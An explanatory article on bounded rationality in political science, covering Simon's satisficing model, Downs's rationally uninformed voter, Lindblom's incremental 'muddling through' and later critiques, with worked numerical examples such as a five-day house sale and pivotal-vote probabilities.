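# Bounded rationality in political science: models of choice under limited information

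## What does it mean to call a political actor boundedly rational?

Bounded rationality is the idea that people pursue their goals with limited knowledge, attention and ability to calculate, so their choices depend on how they search for options, how they simplify them and when they stop searching. Herbert Simon, who trained as a political scientist, introduced the term in 1957. He wanted to replace the "economic man" of textbook theory, who knows every option, foresees the consequences of each and can work out which is best. Political scientists have since applied the idea to voters, legislators, budget officers, party leaders and heads of government.

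To call a political actor boundedly rational is to compare their choices with those of a fully rational actor, who makes the best possible use of whatever information she has and, when the outcome also depends on other people, responds as well as possible to what they do. Simon thought that real people mostly cannot meet this standard.

### The fully rational benchmark

Expected utility is the average value of an option's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* compares two bets. The first carries even chances of losing €10 or winning €20. The second has the same amounts at stake, but a loss is twice as likely as a win. To someone who cares only about money and values every euro equally, the first bet is worth €5 on average and the second €0, so she takes the first. To choose between tax plans this way, a finance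 minister would do the same calculation with many more outcomes.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that anyone whose preferences meet a few consistency conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility. Such a person must be able to rank any two prospects, without circular preferences. She may not hold one outcome to be infinitely better than another. And if she prefers one prospect to a second, mixing each with the same third prospect must not reverse her preference. Complying with the theory is harder than these conditions suggest, because a minister choosing a budget must rank every pair of possible budgets, attach a probability to each consequence, and know everything that follows logically from what she already believes. The statistician Leonard Savage pointed out that someone betting on a remote digit of pi would have to compute the digit to comply fully with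 the theory, even if the computing cost more than the prize.

Bayesian updating means revising a belief in response to evidence exactly as probability theory requires. Suppose a voter gives a new mayor a 30 percent chance of being competent. She believes that competent mayors get a clean audit 80 percent of the time and incompetent ones 40 percent. The audit comes back clean. Of 100 such mayors, 24 would be competent with a clean audit (80 percent of 30) and 28 incompetent with a clean audit (40 percent of 70), so her belief should rise to 24 in 52, or about 46 percent. She could easily go much higher by neglecting the 30 percent she began with. She also has to repeat this calculation, with sensible numbers, every time she learns something new about the mayor.

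The benchmark for games is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. For example, two left-wing parties may face one right-wing rival for a seat that goes to whoever gets the most votes. If both run, they split the left's vote and lose. If neither runs, they also lose. If only one runs, it wins, and the other gets an ally in office, which it prefers to defeat but not to winning the seat itself. Leaving randomised strategies aside, this game has two equilibria, one for each party standing down. Even if both parties understand the game perfectly, they may still run against each other, because neither can deduce which equilibrium the other expects. Each needs a correct expectation about the other, which has to come from outside the game.

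In chess, by contrast, a best line of play exists, but nobody can compute it. Simon pointed out that finding it by brute force would mean evaluating more positions than there are molecules in the universe.

### Missing facts and missing capacity

People often confuse limited information with bounded rationality. A minister who does not know next year's oil price lacks information but may still be fully rational, since she can put probabilities on the possible prices and choose the option with the highest expected utility. Another minister may have the forecasts, debt tables and departmental bids on her desk and be unable to work out what they jointly imply. More information would not help her, and hers are the limits that Simon was writing about.

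The best-known case of the first kind comes from Anthony Downs, an economist who applied market reasoning to elections. *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy* (Downs 1957) uses "rational" to mean efficient, so a rational citizen does only those things whose marginal return exceeds their marginal cost. This rule applies to gathering information, which takes time even when the information is free. The return on information is the gain from voting for the right party instead of the wrong one, but a voter gets that gain only if her vote is pivotal, meaning that it changes who wins.

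The chance that one vote decides an American presidential election is the probability that the voter's state is necessary for victory in the electoral college, multiplied by the probability that the state's vote is tied if so. Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, calculated this from state forecasts made a week before the 2008 election. They put the chance at about 1 in 10 million in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, where a single vote mattered most, and 1 in 60 million on average across the country.

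Suppose that the better candidate's victory is worth $10,000 to a selfish voter in one of those four states. Learning which candidate is better is then worth at most $10,000 divided by 10 million, or a tenth of a cent. It is worth that much only if she would otherwise have voted the wrong way, and half as much if she would have tossed a coin. For the 2016 election, Gelman (2016) estimated the chance of casting a decisive vote to be as high as 1 in a million in New Hampshire and Colorado, which raises the value to one cent, and negligible in safe states such as Oklahoma and Wyoming. Even one cent would not compensate a voter for spending ten minutes reading a party programme.

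So the voter stays uninformed, apart from what she hears without effort in conversation or on the car radio, and she is fully rational in doing so. Downs drew this conclusion himself and called it startling. He also saw why it conflicts with ordinary ideas of good citizenship. Everyone gains from a well-informed electorate, but each citizen gets that benefit whether or not she contributes to it, so each has a reason to leave it to others to become informed.

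The result depends on some assumptions unrelated to rationality. Downs allowed that learning about politics can be worthwhile for a citizen who enjoys it, expects a very close race, or wants to persuade others or lobby the government. Selfishness is also an assumption about goals, as the statistician Andrew Gelman argues in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024). If a voter thinks the better candidate is worth $10 to each of 300 million people, and cares about their money as much as her own, the stake is $3 billion and the information is worth up to $300.

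Nor can the chance of being pivotal shrink without limit, at least in a close race. Gelman was discussing a proof by the philosopher Toby Ord for elections without an electoral college. If the forecast of the vote share has a single peak, the chance of a decisive vote is at least twice the underdog's chance of winning, divided by the number of voters. The reasoning is short. The underdog's winning chances have to spread over all the results on the far side of a tie, and with one peak, on the favourite's side, they lie thickest right next to the tie. With a million voters and an underdog who has a one-in-four chance, the floor is 1 in 2 million. (Whether such numbers explain why people turn out at all is a further question.)

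Downs's citizen may well vote by party, so from outside he may look identical to a voter who always picks one party's candidate and has never asked how well the label predicts anything. Downs argued that ideologies and labels exist partly to save voters the trouble of comparing policies, and that relying on them is rational if the voter has found that a party's ideology corresponds to what it does in office. The two voters would behave differently if the party abandoned its old policies and both learned of it without any effort. Downs's citizen would stop relying on the label, while the other would keep voting as before. Surveys showing that voters know little about politics therefore cannot settle which kind of voter a country has, because that depends on what voters do with facts they already have.

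Many economists, following George Stigler's 1961 work on the cost of information, define bounded rationality as maximisation under extra constraints. By this definition, the loyal party voter is also a maximiser once we count the effort of thinking, since she economises on thought instead of on reading. Simon meant something else. Working out how much thinking is worthwhile is itself a calculation, often a harder one than the original problem. Savage suspected that a theory that included the effort of thinking would run into paradox, though he could not prove it.

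### Two ways of judging a choice

In *Human Nature in Politics*, Simon (1985) explained his view with a distinction borrowed from American constitutional law, which separates procedural due process (whether the state followed a fair procedure) from substantive due process (the content of the result). In his version, a person is substantively rational if she chooses the option that is in fact best, given her goals and situation. She is procedurally rational if she chooses by a reasonable process, given what she knows and can compute.

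The quality of a choice can differ from the quality of the procedure that produced it. A legislator with one night to read a thousand-page bill may copy the vote of a colleague who knows the subject and shares her aims. That procedure is sensible, but it may still lead her to vote the wrong way. Another legislator may toss a coin and happen to pick the better bill.

The distinction matters most where no one can find the best option. Simon's *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976) illustrates this with two problems from applied mathematics. The first is to find the cheapest diet that meets a list of nutritional requirements when all prices are known. It has only one right answer, which a standard algorithm can find. The second is the travelling salesman's problem of finding the shortest route through many cities. A shortest route exists, but the number of possible routes grows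 so fast with the number of cities that checking them all soon becomes impractical, even for computers. It then makes little sense to advise anyone to take the best route. It is more useful to explain how to find a good one with a tolerable amount of effort, for instance by searching selectively and stopping at a route that is good enough, which Simon called satisficing.

Simon thought that politics mostly resembles the second problem, and that this changes the political scientist's job. A researcher can predict what a substantively rational actor will do from her goals and the objective situation alone. To predict what a procedurally rational actor will do, the researcher must find out how she sees the situation, what information she has and what inferences she can draw from it, which takes fieldwork. Simon believed that the procedural view had prevailed among the behaviourally minded political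 scientists of his generation. He dated the arrival of the substantive view to Downs's 1957 book, which he called the "first nudgings of this new camel into the tent".

Simon wrote that people usually have reasons for what they do, and he rejected the common reading of "bounded" as a polite word for "stupid" or "irrational". When we call behaviour irrational, we may mean that it serves one goal at the expense of others we think more important, that the person has her facts wrong or drew the wrong conclusion from them, that she overlooked an alternative, or that she has a poor method for predicting the future. All of these are failures of someone pursuing a goal, and Simon wanted to classify them all as bounded rationality.

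Simon excluded from bounded rationality passion strong enough to take over the whole decision, which he thought was rare. Much one-sided judgment comes from narrow attention and needs no passion. After the oil shock of the 1970s, for example, energy supply pushed the environment down the list of public priorities for years.

If nearly every mistake counts as bounded rationality, the label alone predicts nothing, since it fits both the voter who overreacts to a scandal and the voter who ignores it. Simon accepted this when he wrote that there is no way to say in advance where the boundaries lie. A model of bounded rationality is useful only when it names a particular procedure, so that researchers can check whether people follow it.

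### Coping with hard tasks, failing at easy ones

Scholars who accept all this still disagree about how good the resulting choices are. In *Bounded Rationality and Politics*, the political economist Jonathan Bendor (2010) goes back to Simon to reconcile traditions that he considers incomplete on their own. He finds two orientations in political science. Those who see the glass as half full stress how often people do reasonably well at very complex tasks despite their limits. They include Simon and Charles Lindblom, who in 1959 described policy making as "muddling through". Those who see it as half empty stress the mistakes that people make in simple tasks, and most of them follow the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman.

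The two groups studied different people. Aaron Wildavsky, who applied Simon's and Lindblom's ideas to the American federal budget, conducted 160 interviews with agency heads, budget officers, congressmen and their staff. According to Bendor, he came away respecting them for managing an extremely difficult job. Tversky and Kahneman gave subjects short problems with known right answers. In some of their experiments, as Simon described them, people revised their estimates without regard to how reliable the new evidence was and seemed to ignore the prior probabilities, the same mistake made by the voter who forgets her 30 percent. In other experiments, reviewed by the psychologist Ward Edwards, subjects made the opposite error, revising their beliefs far less than Bayes' theorem requires.

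Simon described bounded rationality as having two parts, the capacities of the mind and the structure of the task, which he compared to the blades of a pair of scissors. Bendor complains that many social scientists keep only the first and treat bounded rationality as a verdict on human intelligence. But a mental limit affects a choice only when the task is demanding enough to reach it. We learn nothing about how someone thinks by offering her either a quarter or a dime, because the choice is too easy.

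One explanation for people's mistakes on seemingly easy laboratory tasks is that the tasks are easy mainly for the experimenter. In one classic design, subjects see a random sequence in which 70 percent of the symbols are X and 30 percent are O, and earn a reward for each correct guess about the next one. Always guessing X would be right 70 percent of the time, but almost nobody does it. Subjects guess X on about 70 percent of trials and O on the rest, which makes them right only 58 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Simon noted that they behave as though the sequence had a pattern and they were trying to extrapolate it. Looking for patterns is often sensible outside a laboratory, but it is an error here, and a campaign or a news channel can exploit the habit. Researchers who emphasize people's errors therefore have a real finding, but it does not automatically apply to officials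 who work on familiar problems and have time to learn from them.

The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer differs from both. He studies what he calls fast and frugal heuristics, simple rules that use only part of the available information. One of them, take-the-best, compares two options one cue at a time, starting with the most informative, and chooses between them using the first cue on which they differ. Lindblom's officials simplify because they have no choice, but Gigerenzer makes the stronger claim that ignoring information can make a judgment more accurate. With Jean Czerlinski and Daniel Goldstein, he found in 1999 that counting the cues for and against, with equal weights, predicted new cases better than linear regression when samples were small. Regression estimates a weight for each cue, and with little data those weights partly reflect chance features of the sample.

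It can be hard to know which simple rule to use. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no single simple model does well on all the standard test data, though for almost every data set some simple model does. A voter who relies on one cue may therefore do very well or very badly, depending on whether the cue suits the election, and she can't tell from the cue itself whether it does.

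Part of the disagreement is also about the theory's purpose. A descriptive theory concerns how people decide, a normative one sets the standard for judging decisions, and a prescriptive one concerns what people with given abilities ought to do. The encyclopedia illustrates the difference with arithmetic, whose axioms fix what counts as a correct sum but do not describe how children add, and nobody would teach addition by reciting them. Similarly, Simon held in his early work that expected utility is the right standard for a choice, but denied that anyone chooses by computing it. Tversky and Kahneman needed such a standard to call anything a bias. Gigerenzer often judges a decision rule by how well it predicts, so he can praise a voter whom they would criticize.

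A common proposal is to judge votes by asking how people would have voted if they had been fully informed. This may be a good normative standard, but "become fully informed" is a poor prescription for someone with a job, children and a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election. Such a voter would do better with a short list of cues and some idea of when each one misleads.

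## How did Herbert Simon model choice by a limited mind?

Simon's theory of how people choose began with a study of public recreation in Milwaukee, his home town, which he carried out in 1934 and 1935 as a student at the University of Chicago. The school board and the public works department managed the city's playgrounds jointly. Their heads agreed on the programme's purpose and did not seem to be competing for power, but they argued constantly over how to divide the money between maintaining the grounds and supervising the children. According to Simon's economics textbooks, they should have moved money from one use to the other until the last dollar spent on each did equal good.

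Simon explained in his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), that the public works and recreation managers could not divide the playground budget by comparing what a dollar bought in each use, because nobody could measure it. The public works manager thought of a playground as a green space in a crowded city, and the recreation manager thought of it as a place where children could play with adult help. Each judged the budget by a smaller goal whose results were visible. In 1958, Simon and DeWitt Dearborn found the same habit among executives who had read a casebook description of a company. Sales and accounting executives saw a sales problem, while manufacturing executives saw a problem of internal organisation.

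Simon finished his doctoral studies in political science in 1943 and published *Administrative Behavior*, a book about decisions in public agencies, in 1947. He later described it as preparation for a theory more than a theory itself. It explained where people fall short of full rationality much more fully than how they choose instead.

Simon worked out an answer in the summer of 1952 with Herbert Bohnert, Norman Dalkey, Gerald Thompson and Robert Wolfson, and gave them much of the credit. He wrote the first draft (Simon 1953) as a consultant to the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked largely for the American military. He developed it further with the Cowles Commission, a group of economists who used mathematics and statistics, and published it in 1955 under the same title, *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*. A companion paper, *Rational Choice and the Structure of the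 Environment*, followed in 1956. His 1957 book *Models of Man* reprinted both papers and introduced the term "bounded rationality". The historian Lorraine Daston notes in *Simon and the Sirens* (2015) that the idea was already present in his Chicago work.

In *Satisficing*, Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) found only 35 citations of Simon's 1955 paper up to 1969. By September 2023, Google Scholar listed 23,991, according to Giarlotta and Petralia (2024) in *Simon's bounded rationality*.

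### The parts of a choice

Simon's 1955 model starts from elements it shares with fully rational models, including the set of options open to a person and the smaller set that the person considers. Suppose a mayor needs money for a new clinic. She is considering selling a car park, raising parking fees and bidding for a state grant. She could also lease out an empty bus depot, but nobody has thought of it.

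Each option leads to one or more possible outcomes. Selling the car park will certainly raise $6 million. Higher fees will raise $9 million if drivers keep coming and $4 million if they stay away. The grant is worth $14 million if the state approves the bid and nothing if it refuses. The mayor also gives each outcome a value, or pay-off, which for simplicity is the money raised. She may also know how likely the outcomes are. Suppose that for both the fees and the grant, the two outcomes are equally likely.

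Simon listed three classical rules for choosing among such options:

- **Max-min** means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The mayor sells the car park, because its worst outcome is $6 million, against $4 million for the fees and nothing for the grant.
- **Expected value** is the familiar expected-utility rule. The mayor bids for the grant, which averages $7 million, against $6.5 million for the fees and $6 million for the car park.
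- **Certainty** applies when she knows what each option will lead to. If she knew that the drivers would keep coming and the state would refuse, she would raise the fees.

The mayor has the same goal in all three cases, but her choice depends on what she assumes about the future. None of the rules accounts for consequences that nobody anticipated.

Simon saw "a complete lack of evidence" that people perform such computations in choices of any complexity. He conceded that introspection cannot rule out the possibility that the unconscious makes better decisions than the conscious mind. He relied on common experience because, in his view, psychologists knew too little about choice to support a definitive theory. He did not claim that people use his simplifications all the time.

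Simon's main conceptual step was to treat mental limits as part of the problem a decision-maker has to solve. An animal's top speed restricts what it can do, just as a river does, and Simon reasoned that a limit on computing does too. Some of what we call the environment may therefore, he wrote, lie "within the skin of the biological organism".

### Good enough instead of best

Simon's first simplification was to reduce the pay-offs to two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory. The boundary between them is the aspiration level, a term he took from psychologists such as Kurt Lewin, who studied in the 1930s how people set their own goals. The chooser looks for satisfactory outcomes, and then for an option that can lead only to them.

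If the mayor needs at least $5 million, only the car park qualifies. The grant is the best option on average but might bring in nothing. The rule is therefore cautious, and any option that passes it will meet her minimum, provided she has foreseen the possible outcomes correctly. Simon's 1953 draft also listed looser rules, such as accepting an option if its average pay-off is high enough or its chance of an unsatisfactory outcome is small enough, but the published article has only the strict one.

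An obvious objection to using two values is that they ignore differences between satisfactory outcomes. Simon imagined someone selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. Offers of $16,000 and $25,000 are then both satisfactory, yet any sensible seller prefers $25,000. Simon answered that the seller may never have to compare them, because offers often arrive one at a time and she has to accept or refuse each before she sees the next. In other cases, extra money above a certain point may matter so little that two values are a fair approximation. Neither answer covers a seller who has both offers at once and cares about the difference. She should take the higher one, and her mental limits don't prevent her from doing so.

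The second simplification is to gather only the information needed to find a satisfactory option. At the start, the chooser may have only a rough idea of which option leads where. She can begin with the outcomes she would accept and investigate only the options that seem likely to lead to them. The mayor might get two valuations of the car park, find both above $5 million, and stop. She would not have to estimate the odds of winning the grant. She also would not have to calculate whether more information is worth gathering, because with two-valued pay-offs no other option can be better than one that is certain to be satisfactory.

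Simon thought that chess players often work this way. At the twentieth move, White picks out a move that seems to lead to a clearly won position and checks Black's possible replies. If every reply leads to a won position, White plays the move. If Black has a reply that avoids this, White drops the move and considers another. White only has to notice when a won position has turned into a drawn or lost one, and does not have to score every position on a fine scale.

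Simon tried his procedure on two middle-game chess positions. With some 30 legal moves at every turn, a sequence of sixteen moves, eight by each side, allows about 10<sup>24</sup> legal variations. Using his procedure, he had to examine fewer than 100. This was a small test that he ran on himself, and the positions probably suited him, since the 1953 draft describes two "combinations", forcing attacks that leave the opponent few replies. He acknowledged that the reduction depends on the game, because a good share of the positions that are in fact won must be clearly won.

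The third simplification deals with goals that have no common scale. The chooser sets a separate aspiration level for each goal and accepts any option that meets them all. Simon's example was someone comparing jobs by salary, climate, pleasantness of work and prestige. The Milwaukee managers could not calculate how many hours of supervision a new fence was worth. With this method, they could have looked for a budget that kept every playground safe and put an adult at each one on summer afternoons.

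Simon noticed that the same method fits group decisions, with one aspiration level for each member. A coalition cabinet, for example, can look for a budget acceptable to every party without first agreeing on how much weight to give each party's wishes. The economist Reinhard Selten later built a theory on this idea. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the decision-makers in his theory pursue several goals that they cannot combine into one ranking, and they raise or lower their aspiration for each goal depending on what is feasible.

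The last simplification determines which option is chosen when several are good enough. People often look at options one after another, so the chooser takes the first satisfactory one and stops. If the mayor needed only $4 million, both the car park and the parking fees would qualify, and she would choose whichever she looked at first. The order of the options can therefore change the result, which would not happen if she compared them all. Simon admitted that he had no theory of that order. A chess player who finds one way to force checkmate plays it without looking for another, so we cannot predict which one she will play without knowing the order of her search. In a house sale, the buyers determine the order in which offers arrive, so the model predicts exactly which offer the seller will accept.

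Simon named this satisficing in the 1956 paper. He still saw it as second best, writing in 1957 of people "who satisfice because they have not the wits to maximize".

### When nothing is good enough

A chooser who insists on a satisfactory option may not find one. If the mayor wants at least $7 million for certain, none of her three options will do. She can either lower her aspiration to $6 million and sell the car park, or keep it, look for more options, and perhaps discover that the bus depot would lease for $8 million.

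In Simon's account, aspirations rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are hard to find. The set of options a person considers also grows when the search goes badly and shrinks when it goes well. Simon thought people differ in how much they rely on each response, and that the more persistent ones mostly widen the search. He had informal evidence of such widening. He gave students and friends a problem about running a hot-dog stand, in which one option promised either a large profit or ruin at unknown odds. They were very reluctant to stick to the options allowed and tried to invent safer ones.

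Moving aspirations tend to ensure that a solution exists, because each failure lowers the bar until something clears it. They also narrow the choice when there are too many solutions, because each easy success raises the bar until few options are left. Simon wrote "tend", and rightly. A deadline may pass before the bar has fallen far enough, and some people will not lower it on a matter of principle. He suspected that aspirations might not move up and down at the same speed, and he called the whole principle vague, leaving it to others to define the adjustment formally. (Political scientists have since done so in models of how citizens learn whether to vote.)

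If aspirations depend on experience, two mayors with the same goals, options and information may choose differently because one had an easy year and the other a hard one. For a fully rational mayor, last year's luck matters only if it changes her resources or gives her information about this year. The two theories therefore make different predictions, at least in principle.

Researchers can rarely observe an aspiration level. Giarlotta and Petralia suggest that this helps explain why economists were slow to take up Simon's approach, since the meaning of satisficing depends so much on context that it may be unclear what behaviour would refute it. If a researcher infers the mayor's threshold from what she chose, almost any choice will fit. A test requires either an independent measure of the threshold, taken in advance, or a setting in which the researcher knows the order of the options and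 can check whether people stop where a threshold would make them stop.

### Selling a house in five days

In an appendix to the 1955 paper, Simon worked out how a seller with unlimited computing power would set her threshold. (In his Nobel lecture he misremembered the example as part of the 1956 paper.) His general formula is easier to follow with numbers.

Suppose the seller gets one offer a day for five days. Each offer is equally likely to be anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000, whatever the earlier offers were. She must accept or refuse each offer on the spot, and if she reaches the fifth day she has to take whatever comes. Under Simon's formula, she accepts an offer if it is higher than the price she can expect on average by refusing it and choosing optimally from then on. She has to calculate that price backwards from the last day.

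On day five she takes any offer, which is worth $15,000 on average. So on day four she should accept anything above $15,000. Half of all offers are that high, and these average $17,500. The other half of the time she waits and gets $15,000 on average. Her prospects at the start of day four are therefore worth 0.5 × $17,500 + 0.5 × $15,000 = $16,250, which becomes her threshold for day three. An offer beats $16,250 with a probability of 37.5 percent, and such offers average $18,125. Her prospects at the start of day three are worth 0.375 × $18,125 + 0.625 × $16,250 = $16,953. Two more such steps complete the plan.

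| Day | Lowest offer to accept | Chance that the day's offer is high enough | Average price if the house is unsold that morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $17,417 | 26% | $17,751 |
| 2 | $16,953 | 30% | $17,417 |
| 3 | $16,250 | 37.5% | $16,953 |
| 4 | $15,000 | 50% | $16,250 |
| 5 | any | 100% | $15,000 |

Her optimal plan thus brings in $17,751 on average. A satisficer who holds out for at least $15,000 on each of the first four days does almost as well. The chance that she refuses all four offers is (1/2)⁴, or 1 in 16, and she then gets $15,000 on average. Otherwise she sells for $17,500 on average. Her expected price is (15/16 × $17,500) + (1/16 × $15,000) = $17,344, which is $407, or about 2 percent, less than the optimum. Taking the first offer would bring $15,000 on average, so the satisficer gets 85 percent of what can be gained by waiting.

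To build the table, the optimal seller must know the range of the offers, how likely each price is, and how many more offers will come. She must also know that one offer tells her nothing about the next. Simon observed that she needs "virtually complete information" about the offers in every later period. The satisficer needs only a price in mind and the ability to tell whether an offer is above it.

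The seller's result depends on the threshold, though. A threshold of $16,700 for the first four days would yield about $17,675, only $76 short of the optimum. A threshold of $19,000 would yield about $16,550, because the seller would usually still have the house on the last day. A satisficer who does not know what houses sell for may choose a bad threshold, and the model as described so far includes no account of how to arrive at a good first one.

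Simon proposed what he called "a more bumbling kind of rationality". The seller starts with a high price, watches the offers and adjusts until one is acceptable, without calculating any probabilities. Suppose the market has collapsed without her knowledge, and offers now range evenly from $8,000 to $14,000. If she follows the table, she refuses every offer for four days and gets $11,000 on average on the fifth. The satisficer with a fixed threshold of $15,000 also averages $11,000. A third seller, who starts at $15,000 and lowers her threshold by $1,500 after each day without a sale, averages about $12,290. A seller who knew the new range could average at most about $12,650.

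If the market is as good as the sellers first believed, the third seller loses by being flexible. She averages $16,967, which is $377 less than the satisficer who keeps her minimum price fixed. Which of them does better depends on how likely a collapse is, and they may not know that. A fully rational seller who had allowed for a collapse in advance would also learn from low offers and do better on average than any of the others, but she would need a probability for each kind of market and a much longer calculation.

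Artinger and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from more than 60 years of research. Satisficing usually does worse than optimising when the options, outcomes and probabilities are all known, but it can do better than more complex methods when people cannot list what might happen or compute the best option. Economists who treat a satisficer as a maximiser with search costs are disputing what such models explain, not how well the rules perform.

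### How the environment helps a simple rule

The 1955 paper is mostly about the decision-maker. In its 1956 companion paper, Simon asked how little a creature needs to know or compute if its surroundings are favourable. He imagined a simple organism that has to find food before it starves. It wanders at random, can see a few steps ahead, and goes to the first food it sees.

The organism's chances of survival depend on how common food is, how many paths branch off at each point, how far it can see and how long it can last between meals. Suppose that food lies at 1 point in 10,000, that ten paths lead on from every point, and that the organism sees three steps ahead. Each move then brings 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 new points into view. If it can make 100 moves before it starves, it will see 100,000 points. The chance that none of them has food is 0.9999^100,000, or about 1 in 22,000. The organism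 is therefore very likely to survive without a map, a plan or a way to rank one heap of food above another.

If food is ten times rarer, the chance of starving between two meals rises from 1 in 22,000 to 37 percent, even though the organism follows the same rule. It also rises to 37 percent if food stays as common but the organism sees only two steps ahead. Survival thus depends on both the environment and the organism's abilities, the two blades of Simon's scissors. *Simon's satisficing forager model on a lattice*, a loose computer version of the model, likewise showed that vision and fairly direct movement matter for efficient search where resources are rare.

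Simon extended the argument to creatures with several needs. An animal can look for whatever it currently lacks, without knowing how much water a meal is worth, as long as its surroundings supply each thing often enough. In his autobiography, which Collins (2012) quotes in *Simon's Models of My Life*, Simon added that natural selection works the same way, since survivors only have to be fitter than their losing competitors, not the fittest possible.

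Simon still thought psychologists should study the mind as well as the environment, even though he later used the example of an ant whose path looks complicated mainly because the ground is. The philosopher Marcin Miłkowski explains why in *Models of Environment* (2016). A creature's inner makeup limits how well it can adapt, and it stays the same as the creature moves from one environment to another, so it helps explain behaviour in all of them.

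The same argument applies to a minister who adopts the first workable policy her officials bring her. She will lose little if most workable policies are about equally good, and a lot if they differ greatly. But the minister's options, unlike the organism's food, are chosen by officials who have preferences of their own. If they know what she will accept, they can bring her the policy they like best among those that just meet her standard, and she will stop looking.

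## How do officials choose policies when they cannot compare every option?

Most officials have to draw up their own list of workable policies, often without knowing what each policy would do or agreeing on what it is for. Lindblom (1959), in *The Science of 'Muddling Through'*, described two ways a hypothetical official might make policy on inflation.

The root method, as Charles Lindblom called it, applies the fully rational benchmark to a government department. An official responsible for inflation policy begins by listing everything of value that the policy affects, such as full employment, business profits, small savings and a stable stock market, and works out how much of one is worth how much of another. She then lists every possible policy, from central control of all prices to no controls at all, predicts the results with the help of economic theory, and chooses the policy with the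 highest total value.

Under the branch method, or "successive limited comparisons", an official whose main goal is to keep prices level adds one or two other goals, such as full employment, and ignores the rest. She considers the few policies that occur to her, most of them familiar from past disputes, and predicts their effects from the results of similar small steps in the past. Suppose one policy would hold prices steady at some risk of unemployment, while another would let prices rise by 2 percent with less risk to jobs. She only has to decide which of the two she prefers, without setting a general rate of exchange between prices and jobs, so she chooses her goals and means together. She expects only partial success and plans to repeat the process many times.

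Simon's satisficer compares each option with a threshold, whereas Lindblom's official compares a few options with one another and with present policy. She can therefore improve matters even if she does not know, for example, what rate of inflation would satisfy her.

### The case for small steps

Lindblom thought that nobody could carry out the root method on a large problem. In *Decision-Making in Taxation and Expenditures* (1961), he noted that the American federal budget document ran to 2,000 pages and the printed committee hearings to many thousands more. Dividing the work among committees helps, but someone still has to coordinate them, and each committee develops goals of its own. He thought some problems were so far beyond human ability that tossing a coin would be more sensible than attempting a reasoned solution.

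Officials would not necessarily do worse by trying to be a little more comprehensive. Lindblom said only that a worse result was "quite possible", and he wanted researchers to document how many important comparisons budget makers miss.

The root method also requires officials to know what they are trying to achieve, and they cannot learn this from elections. People who vote for a candidate may dislike her foreign policy, and most spending choices never come up in a campaign. Officials also disagree about what is a goal and what is a means. Lindblom's example was a tax cut, which one politician wants for its own sake and another wants because it may raise employment. Both can vote for it without settling their disagreement. Under the branch method, the usual test of a good policy is therefore that the people involved agree on it, whatever their reasons.

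In a part of the 1959 article headed "Relevance as Well as Realism", Lindblom gave two reasons for keeping the options close to present policy. First, American parties agreed on fundamentals and differed on details such as the level of unemployment benefits, so an official would waste her time studying radical alternatives. Second, she knows more about policies that resemble those already in force and can predict their effects better.

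An official who ignores most of the consequences of a policy will sometimes do damage, but Lindblom argued that other people will look after what she neglects. If her plan for cheap credit hurts farmers, the farm lobby or the agriculture department will complain, and may even head it off. He said that almost every interest in the United States has such a "watchdog". No part of the government was in charge of income distribution, for example, but unions, farm groups, school boards, tax authorities and welfare agencies shaped it by adjusting to one another. He admitted that a watchdog may act too late, and he did not claim that every interest has a strong enough one.

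### Objections, and Lindblom's reply

The political scientist Yehezkel Dror objected in 1964 that small changes are enough only when present policy is fairly satisfactory and the problems and the means of dealing with them stay much the same. An official facing a new epidemic has no present policy to adjust. Agreement is also a biased test of a policy, because anyone who benefits from the present one can refuse to agree to a change.

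A second objection is that a run of small steps can lead somewhere nobody would have chosen. If a city council cuts its bus service by 3 percent a year for twenty years, each cut looks tolerable beside the year before, but by the end the city has lost 46 percent of its service. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni argued similarly in 1967 that incremental decisions may go in circles or drift. He proposed that officials first scan the whole field roughly and then examine a few parts of it closely.

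Lindblom argued in 1959 that an official who moves in small steps can check her predictions after each one and correct mistakes fairly quickly. For the buses, this works only if someone adds up the cuts. In *Still Muddling, Not Yet Through* (1979), he distinguished the size of a change from the method of analysis. An official who analyses only small changes can still change policy fast, because small changes provoke less opposition and can follow one another in quick succession. For example, a programme that grows by 5 percent a year doubles in about fifteen years.

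Lindblom conceded more to critics of his claim that important interests have watchdogs to defend them. By 1979 he thought that business had far more influence than other interests, and that the biggest questions, such as the distribution of wealth and power, were rarely open to bargaining. He still didn't see comprehensive analysis as a remedy, because it was no more feasible than before. His reply therefore answers the charge that small steps are slow better than the charge that agreement protects people who are already well off.

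### Putting muddling through to a formal test

By the 1990s, the informal argument had stalled. Bendor (1995), in *A Model of Muddling Through*, tried to revive it by turning Lindblom's claims into mathematics. In each period of his model, the policy maker chooses only between the current policy and one alternative, which reaches her from outside. The model can be used to examine whether it helps to try repeatedly, to have several people work on the same problem, and to search close to current policy.

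In a simpler, invented example, a training scheme places 40 of every 100 clients in jobs. Each year its manager sees one proposed change, which is equally likely to place four more clients or four fewer. She judges correctly whether it is an improvement 70 percent of the time, and adopts it if she thinks it is. Each year she therefore has a 35 percent chance of gaining four placements and a 15 percent chance of losing four, an average gain of 0.8. After ten years the scheme places 48 of every 100 clients on average. Repeated tries thus help a manager who makes mistakes, though there is a 12 percent chance that the scheme ends up worse than it began.

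More people can help too. If three equally good judges who share her aims decide separately and take a majority vote, they are right 78 percent of the time, and the average gain rises to 1.14 placements a year. But if one of the three wants the scheme to fail and votes for the proposals he thinks are worse, the majority is right only 62 percent of the time and the gain drops to 0.46, less than the manager achieved alone. Repetition also loses its value if control of the scheme alternates between parties with opposite aims, because each undoes the other's work.

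Bendor's general results show the same pattern. The benefits claimed for repeated tries and multiple decision makers depend on the kind of conflict among the decision makers, and they do not hold under some empirically plausible kinds.

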